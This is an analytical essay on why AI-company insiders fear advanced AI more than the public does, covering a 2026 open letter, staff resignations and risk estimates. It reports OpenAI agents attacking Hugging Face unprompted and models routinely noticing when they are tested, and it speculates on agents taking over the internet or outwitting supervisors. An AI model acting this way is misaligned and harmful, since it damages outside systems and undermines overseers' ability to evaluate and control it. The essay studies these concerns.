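On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,134 signatures at launch according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They also argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. So they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were asking for a way to slow down if it became necessary, not for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

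The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, but they disagreed about the danger. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must slow the race to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. So a signature doesn't show that someone feels in danger. Signing was also unlikely to get anyone into trouble at Anthropic, which told CNN it was glad to see broad agreement (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). The signatories were a small minority of the companies' employees. Google alone employs well over 100,000 people, although most don't work on frontier AI.

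In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident in July, when a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, unprompted. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed that every frontier developer should give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits, and governments to coordinate worldwide.

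In the same essay, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He shares Rosalind's hopes and Piotr's fears, and expects both the benefits and the dangers soon. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called a pause infeasible and undesirable, and proposed a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

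Jacob Coxon, a mathematician, resigned from Anthropic in September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model. According to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior staff express more fear in private than to the press. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He told her that he hadn't seen the company compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to do so.

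Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI do what people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads research on how people can supervise AI more capable than themselves, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. Some coverage misreported Hubinger's estimate, including Scripps News' *Gambling with our lives*, which gave it as under 10%.

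Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe a little above 10% thinks it probably won't happen, although a risk that size is still serious. In terms of psychological distance, the danger feels close in time to Hubinger but still unlikely.

Hubinger and Coxon also distinguish present AI from future AI. Hubinger said the risk from present models is low, but he fears that systems that improve themselves will lead to superintelligence, AI that surpasses human abilities. Coxon told CNN that today's models couldn't cause human extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. But he told the Wall Street Journal that "things could be out of control" by the end of next year. He is therefore alarmed more by the pace of AI than by what it can do today.

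Other insiders are less alarmed. In September, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry doesn't need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat. He also said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, so he seems to think companies can handle the dangers separately. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, presumably also knows what Meta's unreleased models can do, but he had signed the July letter and commented that AI "will lead to unprecedented social and safety risks".

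Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use, has blamed "doomers" for the public's hostility to AI. Futurism, which reported his complaint, also cites Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, who finds it funny when people call AI underwhelming. Suleyman may well expect advanced AI as soon as Coxon does without sharing Coxon's fear.

### What the two groups see

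VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, describe AI as underwhelming in daily use but terrifying in its trajectory. They explain the difference by comparing two people. An average manager has little time to experiment, uses AI mostly for searching and for improving emails and presentations, and doesn't understand the excitement. A data scientist at Anthropic watches AI improve all day, then spends evenings and weekends discussing with friends whether it will cure cancer or destroy humankind. These are sketches, not survey results, but they reflect real differences in what insiders and the public see.

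Insiders work with new models weeks before release and see early training results for future models months ahead, according to VandeHei and Allen. They also use AI agents on a scale that few outsiders would recognise, as Wilmers and colleagues found at Anthropic. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to its systems in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, it estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate is less reliable than a simple count because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

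Insiders also see behaviour that customers rarely encounter. Coxon told Mills that it was once science fiction for AI systems to notice they are being tested, but that it is now "just a daily fact" of the work. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has no reason to check whether it behaves differently when it is being tested.

Most people know AI mainly through free chatbots and simple tasks. In February 2026, an essay by Matt Shumer, an investor who runs an AI writing company, set off a dispute about how much these people were missing. Shumer claimed that AI threatened any job done at a screen. He said that when he told an AI agent what app he wanted, it wrote tens of thousands of lines of code, tried out the app and made decisions that called for taste.

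Eadicicco, in *No one can agree on whether AI is the next big thing*, suggests that people disagreed so sharply about the essay partly because they use "AI" to mean different products. At the time, using Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent required a plan costing at least $20 a month. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, compared free AI to an eager but inexperienced intern and paid AI to a seasoned one. James Landay, who co-founded Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, saw little difference, because companies keep moving their better features into free plans.

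Shumer is an imperfect witness. Researchers accused him in 2024 of exaggerating how well his company's model performed, and he apologised. His essay was also vague about which AI he had used and what it had built, though he later told CNN that he had mostly used OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. Landay argued that even an accurate account of programming would reveal little about other work, because a computer can test whether code runs. A paying user who tries an agent on a budget forecast or a difficult letter to a tenant may be much less impressed than Shumer.

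Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in mid-2025 that only 3% of AI users paid for it. If OpenAI's more recent figures are typical, the share is now closer to 8%. Either way, most users have never paid for the tools Shumer was describing.

Many people also learn about advanced AI from what insiders write, without seeing it themselves. Coxon's post had 142 million views within two days, according to VandeHei and Allen, although one person can account for several views. In a poll that Futurism cites, 70% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, so many people object to its pace even if they find their own chatbot unimpressive. But they may be thinking more of job losses, scams and nearby data centres than of AI that improves itself.

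### Better access and heavier use

Insiders may expect more of AI because they have better tools. The free plans give this some support, but staff and the public give similar answers about what AI can do today. There is also a limit to how much a few weeks' head start can explain. Suppose the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, which is close to the trend Wanda, the invented programmer, had seen. Someone with a model six weeks ahead of the public's would see it complete tasks about 27% longer. Someone whose chatbot is a year out of date would see it fail at tasks more than an eighth as long as those the best public model can complete. The gap between the best public AI and the AI people use could therefore matter much more than the gap between released and unreleased models.

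If people use a chatbot that is a year out of date but assume the right pace of progress, their estimates of when advanced AI will arrive should be only about a year too late. To expect it decades later than insiders do, they would also have to assume much slower progress.

Researchers could test the access explanation when a company makes a much better model free. Anthropic, for example, said that Sonnet 4.6, released in the same week as CNN's report, came closer to the performance of its paid-only models. If access matters, a release like this should lead people on free plans to expect advanced AI sooner than they did before, while people who already had a better model should hardly change their answers.

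Insiders also use AI much more than other people, and Claude users who delegate more work to it expect it to take on a larger share of their work. Heavy use could partly explain why insiders expect so much of AI, but it explains their fear poorly. Among Americans, the heaviest users worry less than the general public about every harm in Anthropic's Public Record survey. If use had the same effect inside AI companies, staff who use agents all day would be among the least worried people in the country. Nor does use easily explain Marks's impression that senior employees worry most, unless senior staff use AI more than junior staff, which is far from obvious because many of them spend their days in meetings.

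### Seeing the trend

Seeing AI improve for years may matter more than seeing the latest model early. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who signed the July letter, wrote that the recent pace had been a shock even after three years of evaluating AI's abilities. His colleague Stephanie Chan, who also signed, wrote that in a decade of working on AI she had been surprised every few months "no matter how often I update my predictions". If insiders keep underestimating progress, each new model should lead them to expect advanced AI sooner. But people who signed a letter about the pace of AI are more likely than their colleagues to have found it shocking.

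The strongest evidence of a change in the trend would be AI speeding up AI research. Amodei thinks this has begun, but Anthropic's own measurements showed no sustained doubling of its research speed, according to the September system card (a safety document) for Claude Opus 5.5.

That can be consistent with AI writing 80% of the company's code. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, 40 of them spent writing code. If AI writes 80% of the code and nobody has to check it, the project still takes 68 hours, because the 60 hours spent choosing questions, waiting for experiments and arguing about results don't change. The project goes about 1.5 times as fast, or less if people have to check the code.

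A gain like that would be consistent with both Amodei's essay and the system card. It might feel like more to an employee who watched Claude go from leading almost none of the research to leading a quarter of it in six months. She might reasonably conclude that a doubling is coming. But she would be extrapolating from AI's share of the work, and the speed of the work doesn't have to rise in proportion. General impressions of speed can also be wrong, as in METR's 2025 trial, where programmers thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

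### Incidents behind closed doors

Insiders might also be more afraid because they know about incidents that the public doesn't. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calls the attack on Hugging Face the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI paused its model training afterwards, and Altman, who had long favoured faster progress, said the industry might have to pace itself. This resembles the Norwegian flood survey, in which only people whose own homes had flooded were more concerned about climate change. Amodei seems to have had a similar effect of direct experience in mind when he urged every AI company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

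In this case, though, the company's knowledge didn't stay private for long. According to its technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and it told the public the next day. By the time Anthropic polled its staff and Morning Consult surveyed the public that August, anyone who followed the news could have known about the attack, yet the gap between staff and public was still very large. An agent attacking the wrong target is also a reason to expect harm from AI, but only weak evidence that AI will make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

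Some insiders were also worried long before these incidents. Amodei was already working on AI's risks in 2016. According to Scripps News, he told the New York Times in February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face attack, that he expected something to go wrong with some company's AI, "Hopefully not ours". Incidents may therefore have strengthened existing fears more often than they created new ones. Employees may also know about incidents that never became public, and outsiders can't tell how much these affect their views.

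### Who joins and what they hear

People who work at AI companies may have believed before they applied that advanced AI was near. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. That reputation would attract people who worried about AI's dangers more than people who thought advanced AI was a century away, who would have less reason to care which company was safest.

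Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't deeply absorbed how much was at stake for civilisation, whereas people at Anthropic understood it well. Both companies had some of the world's best models, so if access alone made people afraid, their staff should have been about equally afraid. Selection explains the difference better, since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. But this is one man's impression, and he spent only four months at Anthropic.

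Selection can also make a company's staff look calmer. Some people decline to work at AI companies because they fear what the companies are building, and others, like Coxon, leave for the same reason. A staff survey misses both groups. If many alarmed people resigned in one month, average fear inside the company would fall even though nobody had become less afraid.

But who gets hired can't explain why people change their minds after they join. In 2023 Amodei thought a pause made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. He compared research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says he became convinced only in the past few months that AI developers had to slow their progress. Altman's tone also changed after July. Something they saw or heard while running their companies apparently changed their views, although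 both men also had commercial and political reasons for choosing their words.

Insiders also hear one another's views. Coxon told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic spoke of the "endgame", and that the consensus was that the next year or two would be "crunch time for humanity". He also told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which people used to justify pressing ahead. Staff who hear such things every day will find it easy to picture advanced AI arriving soon, even if they don't work on the technology themselves. A shared culture could also make the staff's answers more alike than their separate experiences would.

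It is hard to tell whether the culture creates the beliefs or the reverse, because people who have all watched the same agents may well start using the same phrases. The disagreements among the July signatories suggest that shared phrases haven't produced full agreement, at least across companies. Researchers could ask employees who move between AI companies the same questions before and after the move. If the two companies' models are about equally good, and the employees' expected dates for advanced AI shift towards those of their new colleagues, culture is probably responsible.

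### Money

Insiders also gain financially if people have high expectations of AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic leads the race that Amodei wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public based on a claimed market of $30 trillion. A company in the lead could benefit if everyone agreed to go more slowly. Even warnings may help to sell the product, since a machine that could take over the internet would have to be very capable. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to shape regulation for its own benefit.

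But executives with similar interests say different things. Huang, whose company earns money from nearly everyone's AI, complains about doomers, while Amodei warns of catastrophe. If financial interest can explain both positions, it can't predict which one an executive will take. It better explains claims that AI will soon be very capable, since almost every AI company can profit from them. Warnings of extinction are riskier for business because they may lead to strict laws or frighten customers. VandeHei and Allen report that AI companies were already worried about public dislike of AI before Coxon's post.

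Coxon had less to gain financially than most. He pointed out to Mills that he no longer profited from a higher valuation for Anthropic. He still held shares in OpenAI, but accusing the company of gambling with people's lives is unlikely to raise its share price.

Money may explain insiders' actions better than their beliefs. Marks attributed AI developers' decision to continue despite the risk partly to commercial incentives and partly to the belief that they are racing against less responsible competitors. An employee who keeps building AI can sincerely fear that it might kill everyone, though some outsiders conclude that the fear must be fake. She may need her salary and think that resigning wouldn't reduce the danger.

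### Why AI may differ from other dangerous industries

Employees rarely warn that their own industry could be catastrophic. Older research suggests that people tend to see the risks of their own industry as smaller than others do. In *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic found that toxicologists who worked for industry saw chemicals as less harmful than other toxicologists did. One explanation, from the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982), is that people dislike thinking of themselves as someone who would choose a dangerous job, so they may persuade themselves that the job is safe.

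Some beliefs fit this pattern. In Pew's survey, company experts trusted AI firms more than university experts did. Public warnings of extinction don't fit it, and there are several possible reasons.

After 20 years without a serious leak, workers in a chemical plant have fairly good evidence that an ordinary day there is safe. AI insiders who fear self-improving systems have no comparable safety record to reassure them, because nobody has built such a system yet.

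AI insiders can also feel better about their work, and find it easier to stay in the job, without denying that the work is dangerous. A welder who worries about fumes may decide that they are harmless, but an AI researcher can instead decide that someone less careful would build the technology if she didn't. Coxon says people at Anthropic believe this.

The danger of AI is also hard to separate from its value. A chemical company gains nothing from admitting that its solvent is poisonous, because customers want it for removing grease. But the abilities that might let an AI system outwit its supervisors would also make it a very good scientist. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases within ten years has to believe that it will become powerful, which makes it easier to believe that it could be dangerous.

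Finally, quitting an AI company doesn't protect employees from an AI catastrophe. Miners who fear a collapse can find work above ground, so those who stay tend to be the least afraid. But if advanced AI killed everyone, it would kill former employees too, which gives some of the most frightened people a reason to stay and try to prevent it. Marks says that is why he does safety research at Anthropic.
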